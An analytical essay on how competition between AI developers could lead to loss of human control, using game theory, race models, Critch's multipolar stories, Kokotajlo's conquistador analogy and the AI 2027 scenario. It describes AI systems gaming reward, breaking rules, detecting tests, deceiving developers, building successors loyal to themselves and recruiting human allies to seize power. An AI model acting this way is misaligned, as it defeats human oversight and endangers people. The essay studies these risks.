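# AI races, failed coordination between humans, and the loss of control over AI

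## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable AI first. The competitors are frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. Many researchers think such a race is dangerous whoever wins it. They argue that humans who do not trust each other will rush, and that rushing will erode safety until they lose control to an AI that none of them understands.

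Race dynamics arise when developers or states move faster or take more risk because they fear falling behind. A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than one they could have reached by acting together. The hoped-for alternative is collective restraint, in which rivals limit their own AI development on the understanding that the others will too. Pacing is a milder aim, which is to slow the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping development.

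### Harari's paradox of trust

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a speech he gave in Beijing in March 2025, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari (2025) described two questions he asks the people who lead AI development. He first asks why they are moving so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them answer that they would rather move carefully and invest more in safety, but that their competitors will not slow down, so if they did, the most ruthless people would dominate the world. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AIs they are building, meaning systems far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The same people say they could.

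Harari thinks experience supports the opposite conclusion. Humans have dealt with each other for thousands of years and know something about the craving for power and what keeps it in check. They have gone from living in bands of a few dozen people to building trade networks that connect billions of strangers. They have almost no experience with AI, and he says even primitive systems can already lie and adopt goals that their developers did not foresee. So he wants humans to build more trust among themselves before they build superintelligence.

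Harari calls AI "alien intelligence". In an interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he explained that he means an agent that processes information and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans, not something from outer space, so nobody can assume its motives are like ours. His usual example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that had not occurred to human players in thousands of years. Harari also holds that a machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change on its own, which is why he gives little weight to its designers' good intentions. A critic could fairly object that this builds unpredictability into the definition of AI.

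The paradox is also less of a contradiction than it sounds. Developers can train and test their own AI, but not a rival. They also don't need to trust their AI very much. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as ruinous as losing control, whether or not China controls what it builds. A government that cares about its own survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. The decision depends on the assumption that the rival's conduct is fixed. An agreement that lowered the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

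In his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also calls AI alien, but on more technical grounds than Harari does. He writes that developers grow AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. Because this process differs from the one that produced human intelligence, nobody can assume that AI follows human principles by default, or that it extends them to new situations as a person would. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by monitoring the reasoning they write out before answering, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. He concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.) He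 hopes that voluntary slowdowns, of the kind AI companies attempted together in 2026, will become common until the industry has shared safety bars.

In the same essay he gives reasons for not stopping. He thinks the strongest is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure from other AI. He also writes that OpenAI sees no way to remain at the frontier except by steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI published figures on its progress the same day. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

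Pachocki does not really fit Harari's description of AI leaders, since he does not claim that people can already trust what his company is building. Harari bases this description on conversations with people he does not name. Even if most AI leaders turned out to distrust their own systems, the race could continue, because fear of falling behind may be enough to sustain it.

### Five premises

Put as steps that someone could test, the argument has five premises, though the fourth is partly a conclusion from the ones before it.

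1. Developers and states think that being first is very valuable. In the strongest version the winner gets a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that such a lead would last, because followers can steal or imitate a leading model and a frightened state can sabotage a data centre. But the premise is about what people believe, and a mistaken belief can start a race as well as a true one. Conduct would refute it: governments that invest little in frontier systems, say, or developers that give their best models away. In mid-2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought they saw enough of both to deny that a race to human-level AI was under way.

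2. Safety costs speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat safety as a tax on capability, since tests and staged releases slow a developer down. Proof that safety work pays for itself would refute this, and Pachocki offers some. Training models on human feedback was a step forward in alignment, and it was also key to making early AI assistants. Still, the premise only needs some necessary precautions to cost time, and nobody would call for a slowdown who thought that none did.

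3. Rivals cannot bind each other to be careful. A working agreement, with penalties and with verification (checking from outside whether a party is keeping its commitments), would refute this. Katzke and Futerman think one is feasible, on the ground that a project to build superintelligence would look quite different from civilian uses of AI. Rivals might also turn out not to need binding, if each wants to hold back whenever the other does.

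4. Safety therefore falls below the level that all would choose together. Two different findings would count against this. Competing developers might prove as careful as they would be under an agreement, or they might choose the same low level of safety even if they could settle the matter jointly.

5. Too little safety at high capability means loss of control. Very capable systems that stayed easy to correct, even when their makers had skimped, would refute it. Katzke and Futerman derive support for this premise from the hopes of those who want to race. An AI able to overpower the world's militaries could overpower its makers too, and a lead of that size probably requires very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to adapt the methods of control. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, but they take the figure from surveys of experts, so it measures opinion.

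The first four premises could all be true and the fifth false, in which case the race would produce worse products and more accidents, but humans would stay in charge. Humans could also lose control without a race, since a careful developer with no rivals could fail to solve a hard technical problem.

### Race to the bottom and loss of control

The process behind premise 4 is a race to the bottom, in which rivals match each other's cuts to safety until all have less than each would prefer. Two companies that double their spending without dropping any tests show race dynamics but not a race to the bottom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example of the worry about a race to the bottom in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, in which he says developers might misread leaked details of OpenAI's model design and let their own models become harder to monitor. Others expect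 a race to the top, in which rivals copy each other's good safety practices because staff, customers or regulators reward them.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape what happens to them. There is no agreed official definition, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes as a problem now that a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, counts loss of control among the incidents developers must report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sets a higher bar, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, according to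 *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A model that stopped responding to its operators' instructions for an afternoon might meet the European definition but would not meet the other two.

People can lose control of AI even if no AI system works against them. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to systems too fast or too opaque to oversee. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, without any AI gaining it.

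### Three games

Whether rivals can both hold back depends on what each of them wants, which game theory can express compactly. Two developers, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or go fast. The numbers represent how much each developer values an outcome, with A's number first. Only each developer's ranking of the outcomes matters for telling the games apart.

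In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (here, going fast) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to set out the view of people who favour racing:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had been careful.

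Now swap the 4 and the 3, so that shared care is worth more than a lone lead. The result is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to cooperate:

| Stag hunt | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two outcomes are stable here, both careful and both fast, in the sense that neither developer gains by changing course alone.

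For chicken, go back to the prisoner's dilemma and swap the 2 and the 0 instead. The classic picture is of two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve:

| Chicken | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The worst outcome for both developers is that both go fast, so each would slow down if it were sure the other wouldn't. But each would rather the other slowed down. A developer therefore gains by convincing its rival that it will never slow down, and if both take that stance and hold to it, they get the worst outcome.

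These differences determine which remedies could work. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does not help, because A gains by going fast even if it is certain that B will be careful. The developers need an enforced penalty for going fast. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 2 makes care the better choice whatever the other side does. A penalty between 1 and 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, where each developer does better by being careful if it is assured that the other will be careful too.

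In a stag hunt the developers mainly need to trust each other, and how much trust they need depends on the payoffs. In the table above, A should be careful only if it thinks the probability that B will be careful is above two thirds. Katzke and Futerman, who argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, assign 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to holding back alone. With those payoffs, a probability above one ninth is enough. Verification helps in the prisoner's dilemma by exposing cheaters so they can be punished, and in the stag hunt by giving honest developers a reason to trust each other.

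Different games may fit different decisions that developers make. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Some races may be none of the three. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 each per round, while two safe players get only 1 each. Leaving disaster aside, this is the game theorists call Deadlock, in which both sides prefer to hurry. Over the whole race, a pair that always plays safe earns 59 each, and a pair that never does earns 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Playing safe together is therefore better only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Below that, the players would choose speed even if they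 could make an agreement, and premise 4 would fail.

Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much a lone lead is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is worth less than its advocates suppose, so they lower its value from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and value mutual racing at 1. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because a developer that sees any chance of its rival racing still does better to race. Much of their case therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes a country's opponent less likely to race.

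A stronger belief in premise 5 would change more. A developer convinced that going fast ends in loss of control sees little value in being the only one to go fast, so its preferences become those of the stag hunt. But both sides have to be convinced. If A has stag-hunt preferences while B doubts the danger and has prisoner's dilemma preferences, B will go fast whatever A does, and A's best reply is to go fast too.

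## How competition could lead to loss of control

The fifth premise links too little safety to loss of control but leaves out the steps in between. Competition could lead to loss of control in at least four ways. Developers might skimp on safety work before they train and release a model. They might leave AI research to AI until their own staff can no longer follow it. Companies, governments and armies might hand decisions to AI because people decide too slowly to compete. And an AI with aims of its own might gain power by helping some humans against others. These can happen together, but each rests on its own assumptions, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

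### Less testing and alignment work

Developers shape much of a modern AI system's behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things out and gets a numerical reward when the results look good. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that this reward is only a stand-in for what the trainers want, and that a capable system may find unintended ways to collect it. They think AI systems already break rules knowingly to get reward, and cite the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They add that a system may behave well in training for reasons its trainers don't know, since many different goals would produce the same behaviour there. It may then act differently once people use it elsewhere. Tests may miss this because frontier models can often detect that they are being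 tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

A race leaves less time to find such flaws. Rendall and colleagues add that it draws money and staff away from safety research, makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research, and encourages secrecy that keeps the public from debating the risks. It may also tempt programmers to loosen the restraints on their systems.

Haste can cause loss of control only if developers skip work that would have caught a dangerous flaw. If no known test reveals the flaw, six more months of those tests will only make people more confident. If the flaw is obvious, even a hurried developer will probably notice it. Haste does the most harm when a flaw can be found only with effort and the system is so capable that its developers get no second attempt. Nobody knows how much of the danger comes from cases like this. In a 2023 review of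 the evidence, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

More developers also means more risk, even if none of them hurries. When many parties can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten patient developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases such a system is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real developers share methods and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure for ten would be lower. But more developers would raise it, and a 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build AI that matches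 humans at most tasks. The people behind several of these projects dismissed safety concerns.

### AI research by AI

Recursive self-improvement adds a different problem. Rendall and colleagues think AI companies' use of coding agents is arguably an early stage of such self-improvement.

A company might start by having its researchers read everything their AI agents produce before using it. At the ratio OpenAI reported, a researcher who did nothing but read would have to get through about three days of agent work each day. The company could instead check a sample or have another AI do the checking. A rival that checked less would get its next model sooner, so the company would start to check less as well. After a few generations, the people who approve a new model would still be able to switch it off, but they would know only its test scores and what an AI-written summary said about its design,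 which is too little to judge whether they should.

This can only happen if AI can do the research itself, including choosing what to try, and not just write the code. Human understanding also has to fall behind. People might have time to keep up if progress depends on scarce chips or on experiments that take months no matter how capable the researcher is. Some flaw also has to pass from the AI that does the research to the AI it builds, either by accident or because the older system designs its successor to share its goals.

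That last condition is the most open to dispute. People rely on many things they do not understand, including drugs that regulators approved without knowing why they work, but an AI, unlike a drug, may behave differently because it is in a trial. A stronger objection is that AI could speed up checking as much as building, so no gap would open between them. Whether it does depends partly on how developers divide their AI labour between the two. A developer that fears a rival has reason to put most of it into capability, while one without rivals would also want cheap research but could wait until its staff understood the results.

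### Decisions that people hand over

Even if developers build AI systems that do roughly what their owners ask, humans could still lose control through the way everyone uses them. Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) includes several such stories. "Multipolar" means that many powerful parties use AI, rather than just one ("unipolar").

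In the main story, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that automate their decisions work faster and strike better deals, and the others have to follow or fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other in construction, materials and energy, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They lay off their human staff with generous payouts. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers are being harmed. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and in one version the countries that regulate strictly lose business to those that don't, so they relax their rules. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are still serving people. By the time everyone agrees that the companies aren't, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down, and the companies gradually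 use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can be at the front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The pressure to produce keeps the companies on course by eliminating slower ways of working, including those that involve humans. Aligning or shutting down one AI system may therefore change nothing, because another will take its place. Critch thinks people should also reduce the competitive pressure, for instance by finding ways for rivals to bargain.

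If each company's AI is aligned with its owners, it should warn them about where things are heading, and it could set aside some of the profits to keep them fed, which would cost a rich automated economy very little. The story therefore holds only if the AI systems are somewhat misaligned or the owners give up control themselves. Owners might do that if board meetings slowed a company down so much that its competitors overtook it. Every board would then tell its AI to stop consulting it, while wishing that the other boards would keep holding meetings. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and how bad it gets depends on how much the meetings slow a company down. If they slow it by 1%, a board can accept the delay and keep holding them.

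Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection applies to AI systems because they vary, pass on their traits and differ in how often they are copied. He expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to copy the systems that win, and he expects those systems to be good at replacing human workers, deceiving others and gaining power. But people do the copying, at least at first, and customers who want obedient AI could select for obedience, just as breeders have made dogs far tamer than wolves. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on competition being so fierce that buyers will accept a less obedient system because it performs better.

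*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight. If AI does the work and the fighting, the government has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some rulers who live off oil revenue can ignore theirs. This would be a passive loss of control, because no AI has to seek power for it to happen. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that laws and votes will not protect people whom the economy does not need. Politicians still court pensioners, who do no paid work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and nobody can say how well pensioners' rights would hold up if almost no one worked.

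Armed forces face the pressure to act quickly most directly. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI will leave so little time for decisions in a crisis that states will let it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they won't do this, but the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate launch decisions, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find one attractive. In a story that Critch calls "Flash War", two countries deter each other with AI systems that detect attacks, and one system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In another, humans monitor it but have orders to retaliate if it reports an attack, so their presence makes no difference. Human oversight only helps here if the humans have the time and authority to question the warning.

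### An AI with human allies

An AI that wanted power would start with very little of it. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disputes a common view that it would therefore need some overwhelming technology to defeat the rest of the world. He describes three small European expeditions that won control of huge regions in the early sixteenth century.

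Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later, he made his final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war, took the emperor hostage and ruled for a time through him and other puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had around a thousand men, seized the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents with more cannons than he had. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders had better technology, though not vastly better, and more experience dealing with strangers. All three found allies among people who were already fighting each other.

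In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. The invader persuades some people to obey, wins a battle with their help, and uses the victory to attract more followers. He therefore suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, in which the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. A race would give an AI many possible allies. Lukas Gloor, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggests that an AI could send its own code to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

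The people of Tlaxcala show why anyone would accept such an offer. Aztec territory surrounded their state, and the Aztecs had fought them for generations and cut off their trade. At first they fought the Spaniards, too. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, thought the expedition would probably have been wiped out if two Tlaxcalan leaders had not persuaded their commander that an alliance was the better choice. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), describes the army that took Tenochtitlan as a joint Spanish and Mesoamerican force. In Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, he calls the traditional account, which comes mostly from the conquerors, "just Spanish men aggrandizing their own story". Another article from Oxford University Press goes further, saying that the siege was not a Spanish military action against the Aztecs and that the Spanish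 conquest began only when the city surrendered.

This revision weakens the idea that a few cunning outsiders manipulated everyone else. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting, and they used Cortés as much as he used them. But it also makes the warning for AI more serious, because an AI might not need to trick anyone. Tlaxcala kept privileges under Spanish rule that other peoples lost, so by its own standards it did not choose badly. Yet within a few decades everyone in the region, including the allies of the Spanish, lived under a foreign king.

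The analogy fails in several respects. Nobody in Mexico had built the Spaniards or could inspect them, whereas an AI runs on hardware that somebody owns and can turn off, at least until it has copied itself elsewhere. The Spaniards could also fight for themselves, while an AI without robots needs people to do anything physical. Smallpox helped Cortés and Pizarro. Kokotajlo replies that it killed their allies too and that Afonso succeeded without it, which is true, but Afonso also had more support from home and only captured ports. The choice of cases is also a problem. Kokotajlo found Afonso by guessing that there would be a third example and searching for one, but this only tests whether successes exist. When a listener asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved.

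AI looks more dangerous than Cortés in one respect. He knew almost nothing about Mexico when he arrived, while today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including the history of quarrels they might exploit. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI. The cases do refute the claim that a small force can never take over a large society without overwhelming technology, but because all three are successes, they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

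### A worked scenario: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, combines all four processes in one story. It is a scenario, not evidence. The authors chose each step because they found it plausible, but a long chain of plausible steps can still be very unlikely.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its research with a series of AI models, each helping to build the next. China steals one of the models, and China's leading AI company is soon only a few months behind. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find worrying but inconclusive signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two branches, one for each choice.

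In the race branch, the committee worries about China and carries on after some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. The successor charms officials, gives them excellent advice, and gains a role in the government and the armed forces by repeatedly arguing that China will win otherwise. The American and Chinese AI systems then make a deal that both countries mistake for a peace settlement. In 2030, the AI systems kill nearly all humans with biological weapons.

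In the slowdown branch of AI 2027, the oversight committee restricts Agent-4. OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from communicating in a form that people cannot read, brings in outside researchers and catches the model lying. It then shuts Agent-4 down, returns to an older model and builds new ones whose reasoning people can follow. Meanwhile, the American government gives OpenBrain its domestic competitors' computing power so that the country stays ahead. Humans keep control, but in practice only a very small group of them holds it.

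Humanity survives in the slowdown branch because the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. The two countries do not agree beforehand to hold back, and China still builds an AI that betrays it. The branch resembles the argument for racing made in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government will care about safety once it is ahead, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States pulled away. And the branch depends on a warning sign clear enough for a divided committee to act on. If Agent-4 had hidden its aims a little better, both branches would have ended the same way.

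### Whether a race is necessary or sufficient

A race between AI developers makes loss of control more likely if the chance of it is higher with a race than without one. A race is necessary for loss of control only if the chance without a race is zero, and it guarantees loss of control only if the chance with a race is 100%. People who argue about racing often defend the claim that it makes loss of control more likely, but are taken to mean that it is necessary for loss of control or guarantees it.

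*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the causes of AI risk into misuse by humans, AI systems with the wrong goals, and the effects of AI on society as a whole. It lists competitive pressure and coordination failure separately, as "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe.

Even a perfect agreement to end the race would remove only the share (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the danger. With Roussel and colleagues' 15% as *p*, ending the race would remove two thirds of the danger if *q* were 5%, but only a fifth if *q* were 12%. Both values of *q* are invented, since nobody has a good estimate of it. But someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard should expect *q* to be close to *p*, and so has reason to want a halt to development, because calming the race would not help much.

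*q* is almost certainly above zero. A single unhurried developer would still have to work out why its system behaves well, and the system might detect that it was being tested. Rendall and colleagues point out that apparent success could make developers and governments complacent. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which states treat as permanently reliable because it has not failed yet. A lone developer would also have no competitor to spot its mistakes. But it could stop whenever something looked wrong, which a developer in a race may feel unable to do.

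*p* is also below 100%. A race could end without loss of control if AI progress stalled before systems became dangerous, if hurried alignment work turned out to be good enough, if the leader used its lead to be careful, or if the rivals reached an agreement. It could also end in a war, in which case humans would keep control of AI but suffer terrible harm. Rendall and colleagues think a state might attack a rival's AI programme if it feared that the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, although they doubt that a government would do so while superintelligence still sounded like science fiction.

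The role of competition also depends on how control is lost. A developer working alone could still lose control of its AI through skipped tests or research that nobody understands, and competition mainly makes these failures more likely. Competition plays a much larger part when people hand over decisions to AI. Critch is sure that a single power could also cover the Earth with self-copying factories, but thinks competition makes this more likely because it favours whoever produces fastest. However, the competitors here are mostly the companies and armies that use AI, not its developers. Even if every frontier developer stopped training new models tomorrow, an insurance company would still have reason to automate its decisions before its competitors did. An AI that plays humans off against each other needs them to be divided, but an election or an ordinary border dispute might divide them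 as effectively as an AI race.

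## Models of a single race: how a lead, hostility and information affect safety

How much danger a race adds depends on how close it is, how much each side minds losing, and what the rivals know about each other. Researchers have modeled this with developers who can choose any level of caution, whereas the games above allowed only careful or fast. Nobody can use these models to estimate how likely a disaster is, because nobody has measured their inputs. They are more useful for predicting whether a change would make a race safer or more dangerous, though they disagree on some questions.

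Many models of a single AI race build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

### The leader's choice

In this model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the race ends before the other teams finish.

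A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care which team succeeds, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of *e* above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the team behind. Or it can overtake, which requires safety just below *s* − *D*. Its own AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what overtaking is worth. It has no reason to overtake as long as

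*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead, the chance rises to 80% if enmity is 1. If enmity is 0.2, the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster.

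The leader's own enmity does not affect the result. Even a leader that did not mind losing would cut its safety to *D*/*e*, because otherwise a less careful team would win. At an enmity of 0.5, the team behind chooses a safety level of 0.2, which makes its score equal to the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions. AI developers told Harari much the same about their competitors.

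*D* is easier to picture as time. If developing AI with total safety took a year longer than developing it with no precautions, a lead of 0.2 would be about ten weeks. A six-month American lead over China, for example, could therefore be ample or nearly useless, depending on how long the necessary precautions take.

Enmity here measures how much a team minds a rival's victory, which need not involve hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies, which might mind a rival's victory less if the first mover's advantage is small. Sharing the prize would also reduce enmity. If the loser gets nothing, *e* is 1. If the teams agree that the winner will give the loser 40% of its winnings, losing to a successful rival becomes worth two thirds as much as winning, and *e* falls to one third. With a lead of 0.2, this reduces the chance of disaster from 80%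 to 40%.

### More teams and more information

When every team's capability is public, only the gap between the best two teams matters. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join. With *μ* at 0.5 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

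Its more surprising result is about how information affects the chance of disaster. The table shows that chance, calculated from the report's formulas, for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
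| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. In the first column, a team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. Cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about five percentage points. But the cut also adds a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which takes away five points, so it isn't worth making.

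When both teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader knows how large the gap is. Three quarters of the time, the gap is less than 1, and the leader has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. In the remaining quarter, it is far enough ahead to take every precaution, but it would have done so without this information too. Seeing each other's capabilities therefore makes the teams less safe when the race is close, and never makes them safer.

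A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, since it can win only against an even weaker team. A disaster is therefore likely only if all the teams are weak, which rarely happens with many teams when capability matters a lot. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were almost totally ignorant, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That no longer describes the leading developers well, because they publish test scores and can try each other's products, although they keep some of their best models in-house for a while. Their situation is between the last two rows of the table, and they can't return to the first row.

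### Races that luck can decide

The highest score always wins in this model, so a very small cut to safety can decide a close race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. In its model, a number, *m*, sets how decisive a lead is. If one of two states has a score 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e* again.

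More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has little reason to drop a precaution if luck will probably decide the race. Luck also changes how information affects safety. Public knowledge of capabilities still makes close rivals compete harder and distant ones relax, but the second effect is stronger when luck matters a lot. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public capabilities were safer than private ones until *m* reached about 6, and more dangerous above that. States that knew no one's capability, including their own, remained at least as safe as states that knew only their own.

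Whether openness between AI developers is dangerous therefore depends partly on how predictable AI research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that *m* is high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Their example is the atomic bomb, for which estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and the race had become more decisive. If AI developers can reliably improve their models by training them with more computing power, *m* is in the high range, where publishing capabilities does harm. If the next big step needs an idea nobody has had yet, *m* is in the low range.

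But the result also depends on each side choosing only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their speed at any time. They find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to hold back together, because a company that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. AI developers make new decisions about speed and safety with every model, so models with a single choice describe them badly, except perhaps at a final step that nobody can reverse.

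Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that the loser's precautions don't matter. Real races involve many tests, and a state that ends up losing may cause an accident during one of them. When their model treats overall safety as a weighted average of the two sides' precautions, both become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

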